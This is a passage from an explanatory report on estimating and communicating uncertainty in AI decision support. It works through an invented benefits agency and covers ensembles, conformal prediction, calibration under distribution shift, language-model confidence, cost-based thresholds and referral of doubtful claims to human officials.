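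Bayesian methods are another way to estimate the uncertainty of a single decision. The modeller starts with a range of plausible values for each of the model's internal numbers, updates it using the data, and averages the predictions over the values that remain plausible. Nobody can do this exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it. One approximation that takes little computation, dropout, switches off a random part of the network, scores the claim, and repeats this perhaps 100 times. Another, variational inference, fits a simple probability distribution to each internal number. Ovadia and colleagues found variational inference very promising on small image tasks but difficult to get working on larger ones. According to Heiss and colleagues, a Bayesian model would be well calibrated if the modeller's starting beliefs were right, but in practice people often don't know the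 right ones.

Disagreement between models is an imperfect measure of uncertainty because it also reflects the training procedure, as Young showed. Heiss and colleagues note that developers choose settings such as the learning rate without considering how they affect the disagreement. An ensemble can therefore be too confident about unusual claims and too doubtful about ordinary ones. Temperature scaling would reduce one of these errors and worsen the other.

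JUCAL adjusts two constants for a group of models. One changes how confident each model is, and the other stretches or shrinks the distance between each model's output and the group's average. Stretching adds a lot of doubt where the models already disagree, but changes little where they nearly agree. On text-classification tasks, JUCAL reduced a standard measure of error in the probabilities by up to 15%, and a group of five models sometimes did better than temperature-scaled groups of up to 50. Because stretching depends on some initial disagreement, it has no effect if all five models give the same wrong score to a strange claim.

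### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the score with a prediction set, a list of answers that contains the true one at a rate the user chooses. This rate is the coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a recipe that works with any model. With 99 past claims and a coverage of 90%, the agency would proceed as follows:

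1. Set aside 99 past claims with known answers that the model did not learn from.
2. Give each claim an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer. An overpaid claim that the model scored at 70% has an error score of 0.30, and a correct claim scored at 70% has an error score of 0.70.
3. Sort the error scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. In general the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of past cases and α is the share of misses the user will tolerate. Here it is 100 × 0.9.
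4. For a new claim, include every answer whose error score would be no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.62, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.38. A claim scored at 45% has a 45% probability of an overpayment and a 55% probability of none, so both answers qualify and the set is "either". A claim scored at 10% gets "no overpayment", and one scored at 80% gets "overpayment".

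The guarantee holds because, if the new claim comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its error score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and in that case the set contains the true answer. This is true even for a poor model. If the model's scores were random noise, the sets would still contain the true answer 90% of the time, but they would be too large to be useful.

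The 90% is also an average over the samples of past claims that the agency might have drawn. For a given set of 99 claims, the actual coverage is usually between 83% and 95%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend using about 1,000 cases, which typically keeps the coverage between 88% and 92%. The calculation takes almost no computing time, so most of the effort goes into obtaining those cases with reliable answers.

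The method works for amounts as well as yes-or-no answers. Suppose a model estimates that a claimant's overpayment lies between £40 and £200. The error score of a past case is how far the true amount fell outside the model's range, or a negative number if it fell inside. If the cut-off is £25, the agency widens every range by £25 at each end, so the claimant's range becomes £15 to £225. If the model's ranges are too wide, the cut-off is negative and the agency narrows them.

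### When the average hides the rare answer

Prediction sets with 90% coverage overall can still be useless for the outcome that matters. In the agency's caseload, 95% of claims are correct, so a set that always contains only "no overpayment" has 95% coverage but never covers a real overpayment.

Conformal prediction can come close to this without anyone intending it. Most of the agency's claims are easy, so a cut-off calculated from a sample of its whole caseload might be 0.20 instead of 0.62. An answer would then need a probability of at least 80% to enter the set, and for most real overpayments the set would omit the correct answer. A claim with a 45% probability of overpayment would get an empty set, because neither answer reaches 80%.

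*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) tested the ordinary method on 15 datasets with a coverage target of 90%. Averaged over 315 combinations of dataset and model, the method covered only 30.5% of the rare cases. On one dataset, where the common outcome was 58 times as frequent as the rare one, coverage of the rare cases fell below 1% with some models. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) found the same problem in drug research, where prediction sets for clinical-trial toxicity met the overall target but covered only 4.2% of the rare class.

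The remedy is to run the procedure separately for each answer, using past overpayments to decide when "overpayment" is included in the set and past correct claims to decide when "no overpayment" is. In the 15-dataset comparison, this raised average coverage of the rare cases to 92.2%.

Suppose the agency does this and finds that the set should include "overpayment" for any score of at least 2% and "no overpayment" for any score up to 6%. Its 10,000 claims might then divide as follows.

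| Prediction set | Overpayment | Correct claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overpayment" only | 390 | 950 | 1,340 |
| "Either" | 60 | 1,425 | 1,485 |
| "No overpayment" only | 50 | 7,125 | 7,175 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The sets now cover 450 of the 500 overpayments and 8,550 of the 9,500 correct claims, which is 90% of each. But of the 1,340 claims whose set contains only "overpayment", 390 (29%) were actually overpaid. An official who took such a set to mean that the claim was almost certainly overpaid would be wrong more than twice as often as right. Coverage is the share of overpaid claims whose sets include "overpayment". It does not give the chance that a particular claim was overpaid, so the official still needs a calibrated score for that.

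Separate calibration also needs enough examples of the rare answer. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) gives the minimum number of cases for each answer as 1/α − 1, which is nine for 90% coverage. With only eight, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight error scores, which doesn't exist, so the answer has to go into every set.

The agency can't simply use the overpayments it has on file, because it found most of them by investigating claims with high scores. Overpayments with low scores would be missing, so the cut-off would be too strict. A random sample avoids this, but if 5% of claims are overpaid, the agency would have to investigate about 180 claims to find nine overpayments, and nearly 2,000 to find 99.

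### Coverage for groups and for individuals

Average coverage can be high even when coverage is poor for one group of people, just as it can be when coverage is poor for a rare answer. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Prediction sets that always contain the true answer for group A and never for group B have an overall coverage of 90%. The agency can calibrate the sets separately for each group, and it should report the lowest group coverage next to the average.

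Angelopoulos and Bates also suggest checking coverage separately for each set size. This matters a lot for yes-or-no questions, because "either" is never wrong. If 40% of claims get "either" and the rest get a single answer, 90% overall coverage means that only 50 of every 60 single answers (83%) are right. An official who acts only on single answers will therefore be right less often than the advertised 90%.

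Each claim belongs to several groups at once, and calibrating separately for every combination can require more data than an agency has. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that ordinary prediction sets covered melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, less often than the target and harmless moles more often. It warns that the remedies need separate calibration cases for each diagnosis and each combination of attributes such as sex and skin colour, and that these may be hard to collect for rare conditions. If the benefits agency divided claimants by two sexes, five age bands and ten districts, it would have 100 groups. To calibrate on 99 overpayments in each group, it would need 9,900 overpayments, which would take nearly 20 years to collect even if it found every one.

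Small groups can also fail a test by chance. If the agency checks 20 groups with 50 claims in each, the lowest measured coverage will probably be roughly 80%, even if the true coverage is 90% in every group. The agency should retest a group on new claims before concluding that the sets fail for that group.

When a group shrinks to a single person, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions. Suppose the agency has never seen a claimant with this woman's exact earnings, age and work history. People exactly like her might always be overpaid or never be overpaid, and the agency's records would be consistent with both. To guarantee 90% coverage in both cases, a method would have to include each answer in her set at least 90% of the time, so she would usually get "either". A narrower answer requires an assumption, such as that people with similar earnings have similar risks. That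 assumption may be reasonable, but the 99 past claims can't prove that it holds for her. A supplier who promises "90% certainty for every claimant" is either making such an assumption or misdescribing an average.

### How the estimates hold up when cases change

All these methods learn from past cases, so their estimates can fail when new cases differ. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues published a large comparison on images, text and advertising data. As the data differed more from the training data, every method's uncertainty estimates got worse. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar data but fell behind ensembles as the difference grew. When networks trained on handwritten digits received pictures of something else, most methods still gave confident answers.

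The data in their advertising test most closely resemble a benefits form. They covered 37 million adverts, each described by 13 numbers and 26 categories, and the models predicted whether someone would click. The researchers randomly replaced some categories with unfamiliar ones, roughly as happens when new codes replace old ones. Temperature scaling then gave a worse Brier score than no recalibration. Ensembles did best at most levels of replacement.

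Later work partly confirms this. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 image models and tested them on real changes, such as new scanners, new hospitals and different populations. Ensembles were still among the most effective methods, as was starting from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad range of data. Combining the two gave the best results overall. For single models, it also helped to add a few unrelated pictures to the calibration cases, so that recalibration lowered the model's confidence on unfamiliar inputs. For ensembles, it was better to recalibrate each model before averaging them. These improvements often came with worse calibration on familiar data, so an agency may have to choose between accurate scores for familiar claims and accurate scores for unfamiliar ones.

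Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, are more pessimistic. They tested 16 networks, many of them foundation models for satellite images, on images with simulated cloud and other faults. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles could make up for the loss of calibration. A third method roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15% and the models were still overconfident, so a rule that rejected only low-confidence answers would have accepted many wrong ones.

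The findings on ensembles may differ because the researchers built the ensembles differently. Lehmann and colleagues kept each large network fixed and trained only a small final part, so the members of an ensemble probably shared most of their weaknesses. Many suppliers build products on someone else's foundation model in the same way. Five versions of such a product may give less protection than five networks trained separately from scratch.

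Lehmann and colleagues also searched 152 papers that introduced satellite-image models and found none that reported a measure of calibration. A buyer who wants this measure will probably have to ask for it or test the model herself.

Conformal prediction's guarantee assumes that old and new cases come from the same source, so it no longer holds when the source changes. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) tested conformal methods on seven engineering datasets. On familiar data, they came close to their target coverage on all seven. Coverage fell under moderate changes and fell much further under severe ones, where no method that answered every case kept to the target.

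*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a similar drop in coverage for five models that predict chronic kidney disease. On test data from the same collection as the training data, four of the five reached 90% coverage. On a demonstration set of hospital records from elsewhere, coverage was between 21% and 25% for all five. Detecting such a failure requires comparing the prediction sets with the patients' actual diagnoses.

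If the agency's earnings rules changed, it could investigate 99 recent claims and repeat the calculation. Suppose the 90th smallest error score rose from 0.62 to 0.80. The set would then include every answer with a probability of at least 20%, so claims scored between 20% and 80% would get "either". The agency would regain its 90% coverage and learn that the model had become much less informative.

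This is harder to keep up when detecting benefit fraud. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) uses fraud detection as an example of a task where people keep changing their methods to escape detection and new labels arrive slowly. By the time staff had finished investigating those 99 claims, some of the results might already be out of date.

### Estimates from language models

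A language model usually answers a claimant's question without giving a confidence score. A tester can get one by asking the model how confident it is, reading the probabilities it assigned to the words it produced, or asking the same question many times and comparing the answers.

Asking a model how confident it is takes the least effort and works with any model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and asked them to attach a probability to each answer. Some questions needed careful calculation, and others were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing among four options and reporting 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a human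 volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing with 25% confidence, and the worst scored 0.367.

The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and a newer model was not always better than an older one. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family. One volunteer is a weak basis for comparison with people. Because the questions were deliberately unusual, the results are better evidence of which models have this ability than of how well they would do on benefits law.

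Confidence estimates can be far less accurate on difficult, open-ended work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. The model then tried to solve them. On the 87 problems that were clearly stated and still open, its average estimated chance of success was 61.7%, which would mean about 54 solutions. It solved nine (10.3%), with computer-checked proofs. The calibration error was 0.513.

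| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 |

The model solved nine open problems, which is impressive, but its estimates of its chances were much too high. They still helped show which problems to try. A problem that the model solved had about a 71% chance of having a higher estimate than one it didn't. Recalibration could in principle turn this ranking into usable probabilities, but eight problems are far too few to establish how often the model succeeds when it estimates an 80% chance. The model also chose the problems itself, and a list of problems that look solvable will tend to include many whose difficulty it has underestimated. It might be less overconfident about tasks that other people set.

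Neither study covers the newest models. Together they suggest that a model's stated confidence can be about as good as a person's on short questions but nearly worthless as a probability on long ones, so an agency has to test it on the kinds of questions the agency actually asks.

The probabilities a model assigns to its words can give an earlier warning. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) measured the uncertainty at each step while five small models worked through problems. Uncertainty tended to fall more steeply and less evenly in correct solutions than in incorrect ones. On school mathematics, a simple program using these patterns rated a correct solution above an incorrect one up to 81% of the time, and did nearly as well after only 300 tokens (words or parts of words). On a set of logic puzzles, results for two of the five models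 were close to chance. The method needs access to the model's internal calculations, which suppliers of commercial models often don't give.

Repeated sampling needs only the model's answers. If 17 out of 20 answers to the same question agree, the agency can treat that agreement as a score, but it can't assume the shared answer has an 85% chance of being right until it has checked how often answers with that score are correct on questions with known answers. Generating 20 answers also takes 20 times as much computing as generating one.

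Free-text answers are hard to compare because the same advice can be worded differently. Semantic entropy groups answers that mean the same thing and then calculates the entropy of the groups, with the formula used earlier to separate chance from missing knowledge. Suppose a claimant asks whether she must report a one-off payment, and the model answers ten times, each time in different words. Six answers mean yes, three mean no, and one means that it depends on the amount. Treating each wording as a separate answer gives 3.3 bits of uncertainty, most of which comes from differences in phrasing. Grouping the answers by meaning gives 1.3 bits.

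In *The challenge of uncertainty quantification of large language models in medicine*, Atf, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2025) propose combining semantic entropy with ensembles and dropout to estimate the uncertainty of medical models. When the supplier doesn't give access to a model's internals, they suggest using another model as a stand-in. The stand-in's uncertainty estimates may not match the uncertainty of the model that gives the advice, so a hospital would have to check that those estimates predict the advising model's errors.

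Grouping usually requires a second language model, which can make mistakes, for example by treating "you needn't report it" and "you needn't report it yet" as the same advice. More seriously, sampling detects only inconsistency. If the model learned last year's rule and gives the same outdated answer ten times, the semantic entropy is zero.

### What the methods can detect

The table shows which of the report's main sources of uncertainty each method can detect. None of the methods explains why a model gave its answer, although recalibration, conformal prediction, stated confidence and repeated sampling all work on models whose internal workings cannot be inspected.

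| Method | Training data | Opacity | Changed inputs and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated score | Scores that are too high or too low on average | Nothing | Nothing until recent outcomes arrive |
| Ensemble or Bayesian approximation | Sometimes, a shortage of similar cases | How far the score depends on chance in training, but not why | Sometimes, unfamiliar inputs; not a new meaning for familiar ones |
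| Conformal prediction | Cases that the model finds hard | Nothing | Nothing until recent outcomes arrive |
| A language model's stated confidence | Sometimes, gaps in what the model has learned | Nothing | Sometimes, a question outside its knowledge |
| Repeated sampling and semantic entropy | Questions on which the model's answers vary | Nothing | Sensitivity to wording, if the tester varies it |

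None of the methods in the table can detect that a label measures the wrong thing, and recalibrating against such a label can make a model's scores less accurate. In the earlier example of unequal detection, the files recorded rates of 4% and 2% for two groups whose true rate was 5%. If a model gave both groups the correct 5%, recalibrating each group against the files would change the scores to 4% and 2%. The calibration error measured on those files would then be zero, even though both scores would be wrong.

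Conformal prediction has the same fault, because its coverage guarantee applies to the recorded answer. For the American health-care model that predicted spending, it could produce ranges that contained 90% of patients' future bills in every racial group without showing how ill the patients were. The models in an ensemble trained on those bills would agree about spending, which is the wrong quantity.

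An agency should therefore calibrate and test on cases whose answers it has checked independently. The audit described earlier would re-examine 1,000 randomly chosen old claims from each group and find about 100 overpayments in total. That is just enough to calibrate "overpayment" on 99 cases, but not enough to do so for each group separately. Reusing this audit also avoids investigating another 2,000 households just to collect statistics.

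## Setting the acceptable level of uncertainty and referring cases to people

With a calibrated score of 25%, the invented benefits agency knows how likely an overpayment is, but it still has to decide whether to investigate. The decision depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Deriving the threshold from the costs of error

Suppose a claim has a 25% chance of being an overpayment, and the agency rates the harm of missing an overpayment at 4 and of investigating needlessly at 1. Leaving the claim alone has an expected loss of 0.25 × 4 = 1, while investigating it has an expected loss of 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, so the agency should investigate.

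In general, if p is the probability of an overpayment, investigating is better when

p × cost of a missed overpayment > (1 − p) × cost of a needless investigation

which rearranges to

p > cost of a needless investigation / (cost of a needless investigation + cost of a missed overpayment)

Costs of 1 and 4 give a threshold of 20%. Only the ratio matters, as Cooper and colleagues note, so costs of 10 and 40 would give the same threshold.

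The figure of 1 might cover only the investigator's time. If the agency also counts the claimant's worry and lost working days, and puts a needless investigation at 4, the threshold rises to 50%. Suppose the agency's scores are calibrated and divide its claims as follows.

| Score | Claims | Overpayments |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 8,600 | 66 |
| 10–20% | 600 | 84 |
| 20–40% | 400 | 96 |
| 40–50% | 100 | 44 |
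| Above 50% | 300 | 210 |

At a threshold of 20%, the agency investigates 800 claims, 450 of them needlessly, and misses 150 overpayments. At 50%, it investigates 300 claims, 90 of them needlessly, and misses 290. With the same model and data, the higher threshold results in 360 fewer needless investigations and 140 more missed overpayments.

The formula needs calibrated scores. In tests on the security of electricity networks, *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment* (2019) found that a cost-based threshold reduced risk when scores were calibrated, but risk stayed high when they were not, especially when one type of error cost much more than the other.

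The agency can also reduce the harm its mistakes cause. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, borrow a distinction from disaster planning between a hazard, the people exposed to it and their vulnerability. Nobody can stop an earthquake, but stronger buildings make it less deadly. Similarly, if the agency keeps paying claimants during an investigation, a needless investigation might count as 2 instead of 4, and the threshold would fall to 33%. Zanotti and colleagues add that some uncertainty can't be given a meaningful probability, particularly with general-purpose systems that people may use in ways nobody foresaw. The formula doesn't work in those cases, and restricting what staff may use the system for would be more sensible.

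### Why the threshold is a moral choice

Choosing a threshold means deciding how many people to investigate needlessly for each overpayment found. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, by the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), makes the general argument that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept one. That depends on how serious a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison should demand stronger evidence than someone checking belt buckles for defects. Philosophers call the chance of being wrong in such a decision inductive risk.

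Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report probabilities and leave the choice to whoever has to act. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for monkeys but not for children. The hypothesis that the batch contains no active virus does not determine which of them will receive it, so a scientist who accepted the hypothesis would be making one decision for two very different uses.

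Jeffrey's advice suits a system that outputs scores. Suppose a missed overpayment still has a weight of 4, while a needless letter has a weight of 0.2, a needless investigation 1 and a needless suspension of payments 16. The threshold scores are then about 5% for a letter, 20% for an investigation and 80% for a suspension. A score of 30% would justify a letter or an investigation but not a suspension, and the agency can work this out without knowing how the provider would have weighed these errors.

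If the system outputs only yes or no, the agency can't do this, because someone at the provider has already chosen a threshold and nobody can recover the scores from the flags. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that social values enter even earlier, during training. Training searches for the model with the smallest total penalty for errors, so the modeller must decide how heavily to penalise each kind. Silk (2021), in *Who Is Accountable for Inductive Risk in AI?*, explains that "cost-insensitive" training gives every error the same weight. A provider that trained the agency's model this way would treat a needless investigation as just as bad as a missed overpayment, perhaps without anyone having thought about it.

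Getting scores from the provider solves only part of the problem. Rudner anticipated the advice to report probabilities, and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 25% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 25%. This does not seem to follow, since a person can be 25% confident of something without accepting a further hypothesis about her confidence. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion on practical grounds for scientists who advise governments.

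Heather Douglas gives a stronger answer to Jeffrey in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Scientists risk error when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results, and the people who receive the final figure never see those choices. In animal tests of whether dioxins cause cancer, a stricter standard of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Reducing both kinds of error requires a better experiment, such as one with more animals.

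The benefits agency's records involve similar choices. If past investigators couldn't tell whether 200 claims contained an overpayment, the model's scores would be higher if those claims were all labelled as overpaid than if they were all labelled as correct. An official who sees a score of 25% can't undo the effect of the labelling by picking her own threshold. Jeffrey is still right that the agency should set the threshold, but the agency also needs to know how the provider handled doubtful cases.

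Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025), in *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds*, object that thresholds based on social values face the same charge of arbitrariness as those based on evidence alone. The agency might well struggle to explain why a missed overpayment counts 4 and not 3 or 5. Using 3 would put the threshold at 25%, and using 5 would put it at 17%, so the agency can count the claims that score between the two. The disagreement hardly matters if there are only a few, but if there are hundreds, someone with the authority to answer for the choice has to make it, because formal methods can't resolve every trade-off in an inquiry, as Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) argue in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*.

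### Referring doubtful claims to an official

How much uncertainty is acceptable also depends on what it would take to reduce it, as Lundgren stressed. Suppose the models in an ensemble give a claim probabilities between 10% and 40%. The agency should leave the claim alone if the true figure is 10% and investigate if it is 40%. Because the range straddles the 20% threshold, the system refers the claim to an official, who might be able to resolve the uncertainty by phoning the employer before deciding whether to investigate. A range of 25% to 60% is wider, but it lies entirely above the threshold, so the agency can investigate without a referral.

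Selective classification usually uses a single score and withholds a decision when the model's confidence is too low. If the agency refers every claim that scores between 10% and 40%, officials receive 1,000 claims and the system decides the other 9,000. It gets 212 of those wrong (146 needless investigations and 66 missed overpayments), so its accuracy rises from 94% on all claims to 97.6% on the ones it decides. Researchers call the share of cases the system decides "coverage" (90% here), which is different from the coverage of a prediction set.

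The best range to refer depends on how heavily a review is weighted. Suppose an official always reaches the right answer and each review counts as a loss of 0.4. Referral is then better than leaving a claim alone if 4p is more than 0.4, and better than investigating if 1 − p is more than 0.4, so the agency should refer claims between 10% and 60%. If a review counts as 0.6, the range shrinks to between 15% and 40%. At 0.8, referral is never better, because even a claim at the 20% threshold has an expected loss of only 0.8 without a review.

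Many methods instead refer the cases closest to 50%, where the outcome is hardest to predict. This is a poor rule when the two errors differ in cost. A claim at 50% has an expected cost of 0.5 if the agency investigates it, which is less than the 0.8 for a claim at 20%.

Developers can also set a target, and Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) describe two kinds in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*. Developers can fix the share of cases that the system must decide and minimise its errors, or fix an acceptable error rate and have the system decide as many cases as possible. The second kind must allow for chance, because the error rate in a test can differ from the true rate. If a tester checks 1,000 decisions and finds 20 errors, the observed rate is 2%, but she can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 2.9%. If she tries many rules and keeps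 the best, its result may be due to luck. *ShiftGuard* (2026) considered 315 combinations of method, cut-off and sample size for image classification, and tightened its test to allow for all of them. The same correction would raise the tester's upper limit to about 4%.

Learning to defer uses officials' past decisions to predict which cases they are more likely than the model to get right, a comparison that selective classification leaves out. The system might send officials the claims they can settle by calling an employer, and leave the model to decide those on which officials have done no better. To train such a system, the agency needs reliable data on the outcomes of cases its officials decided, including those they chose not to investigate.

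### When referral widens the gaps between groups

Referral can raise average accuracy and still leave some people worse off. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested it on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models decided fewer cases. In one task, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another. When they decided only the half of cases they were most confident about, instead of every case, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. On a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell.

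The cause was mistakes made with high confidence. One of the datasets contained chest x-rays of patients with fluid around the lung, which doctors commonly drain with a tube. A model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid, and then be confidently wrong about patients who have the fluid but no tube, including some who haven't been diagnosed. A rule that refers only low-confidence cases would not send these patients to a doctor.

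Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by training models to be about equally accurate for every group before any referral. Referral then improved accuracy for all groups. But this method requires knowing which group each training case belongs to, and DWP lacked much of that data for its advances model.

The problem has persisted in later work. Lenders and colleagues used a random forest to predict whether people had high incomes. Withholding the least certain predictions, about a fifth of the total, raised accuracy from 78% to 83%. However, the share of high earners wrongly predicted to have low incomes fell for white men and rose for the other groups. The largest gap in this error rate, between white men and black women, reached 40 percentage points.

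Their alternative also withholds confident predictions that look unfair. It looks for groups that the model seems to treat worse, then compares each person in those groups with the ten most similar white men and the ten most similar people from other groups. This halved the largest gap to 20 points, with 80% accuracy. The effect was weaker on data about reoffending. The method also reverses predictions that look both unfair and uncertain, which an agency should be wary of doing without human review.

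Referral rates can vary with one characteristic but little with another. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict how pupils will answer questions. The models withheld predictions for 19% to 22% of cases whatever the pupil's gender, but for 15% to 18% in the younger year groups and 22% to 29% in the older ones. An agency should check both the share of cases referred and the error rate among decided cases for each group, because either can be uneven when the other is not. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) warns that researchers usually compare only broad groups, which can hide gaps between smaller ones.

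Uneven referral may also be unlawful. In UK law, a rule that applies to everyone can be indirect discrimination if it puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) argue that withholding uncertain predictions from officials could fail this test. Withholding them puts the uncertain cases on a separate track with longer waits and less consistent decisions, and people from groups with little training data are more likely to end up there. Sargeant and colleagues think it is legally safer to show officials every prediction and flag the uncertain ones, although they accept that this may not lead to better decisions.

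Their argument is clearest for credit, where the applicant waits for a loan while someone reviews the file. In the benefits agency, a referral could hurt someone whose payment it delays but help someone the system would otherwise have investigated. The agency would have to compare what happens to each group when the system decides and when a case is referred to a person.

### What reviewers add

The 97.6% accuracy in the agency's example excludes the 1,000 claims that it referred to people, 180 of which contain an overpayment. The table compares three ways of deciding these claims, with a missed overpayment counted as 4 and a needless investigation as 1.

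| Who decides | Needless investigations | Missed overpayments | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, at the 20% threshold | 304 | 84 | 640 |
| Official who gets 80% of each kind right | 164 | 36 | 308 |
| Official who gets 60% of each kind right | 328 | 72 | 616 |

If each review also counts 0.1, the 1,000 reviews add 100. Referring cases to the better official is still much better than using the model alone, but referring them to the other official is worse.

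The same official could be in either row, depending on her workload. A thousand claims a year is about four each working day, or two hours for each claim. If a change in the earnings rules made the model less certain and tripled the referrals, she would have 40 minutes for each. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) takes account of how many cases a reviewer has already handled when deciding whether to refer the next one, and sets upper and lower limits on the reviewer's share. A simple daily limit would also help, provided the agency decides in advance what happens to the claims above it. If it investigated them all automatically, claimants would face investigation because the agency lacked staff.

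An official who can see the model's recommendation may just follow it. The errors then cost 640, as they would without her, and the reviews add another 100. Sargeant and colleagues cite evidence that people often accept incorrect recommendations, and that an explanation makes them more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it is right. Overriding the model doesn't necessarily improve decisions either. In one study they cite, most decision-makers' overrides were no better than random or favoured groups that were already advantaged. A few people did improve on the model, but nobody has found a reliable way to identify them in advance.

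Sargeant and colleagues are most concerned about cases in which the model makes an uncertain prediction in someone's favour and the official overrules it. In the benefits agency, this would mean investigating a claim that scored 15%. The official may have information that the model lacked, or she may distrust people who are paid in cash. To find out, the agency can compare how often it finds an overpayment when it investigates such claims from different groups of claimants.

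It can also add claims with known answers to the officials' queue and attach a wrong recommendation to some of them. Suppose an official sees 50 of these claims with the right recommendation and 50 with the wrong one. If she follows 45 of the right recommendations and 10 of the wrong ones, she is checking the files. If she follows 45 of each, her review delays payments without correcting the model's mistakes.

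## Telling decision-makers how uncertain an output is

An official who reviews a flagged claim needs to know how much to trust the flag. The agency can tell her in several ways, but she can misread any of them.

### One claim in seven forms

Suppose a claim scores 30%, above the agency's 20% threshold, and the March payslip is missing.

| Form | What the official sees | What she may wrongly conclude |
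|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | "The model is right about 94% of claims" | This flag is 94% likely to be right |
| Probability | "30% chance of an overpayment" | 30% of the money was overpaid |
| Interval | "Any overpayment is between £15 and £225 (90% coverage)" | There was an overpayment |
| Prediction set | "Overpayment (90% coverage)" | There is a 90% chance of an overpayment |
| Words | "An overpayment is possible" | Whatever she takes "possible" to mean, perhaps 5% or 60% |
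| Record on similar cases | "90 of 300 flags on claims with incomplete earnings records were right" | The same odds apply even after the employer has confirmed the wages |
| What the system does not know | "No March payslip. The model cannot tell whether the employer reports wages late" | Somebody has checked everything else |

The accuracy figure is a poor guide to whether a single flag is correct, but laypeople find such figures easy to understand. In the user study for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to its users, almost all participants understood an accuracy rate, while many struggled with a margin of error.

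The prediction set is the most misleading of the seven. With the cut-offs used earlier, every score above 6% produces the set "overpayment" alone, although 70% of claims that score 30% are correct. A claim that scores 7% and one that scores 90% would get the same set, but an official with a threshold of 20% should investigate only the second. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues more generally that the best way for a person to use such a set is not fully defined.

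The word "confidence" causes a similar problem. If a model gives a 30% chance of an overpayment, it is 70% confident that there was none, so an official who reads "Flagged. Confidence: 70%" could easily think the chance of an overpayment is 70%. Naming the event is safer, as in "30% chance that an investigator would find an overpayment".

### What the probability means to each side

The provider and the official can interpret even a clearly labelled 30% differently. Bird and colleagues start from a principle in decision theory that people can justify a decision only if the probabilities behind it are their own or come from an expert they trust. If the provider meant the 30% as a statement of belief and the official takes it for the share of past claims, she can't knowingly adopt it.

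Suppose the archive contains only four claims from people with three employers. The provider assumes these claims resemble those from people with two employers, and arrives at a figure of 30%. An official who thinks it comes from hundreds of similar claims will probably trust it more than a colleague's experience. If she knew the figure rested on an assumption, she might ask the colleague first.

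Some models have no explicit probabilities behind them because their builders trained them only to separate one kind of case from another. Bird and colleagues point out that the builders still made judgments about which errors to penalise, and that anyone who uses the model on new cases assumes those cases are interchangeable with the old ones. Bird and colleagues regard every probability as a measure of someone's belief, but they want providers and users to agree on what a probability means, whichever interpretation they choose.

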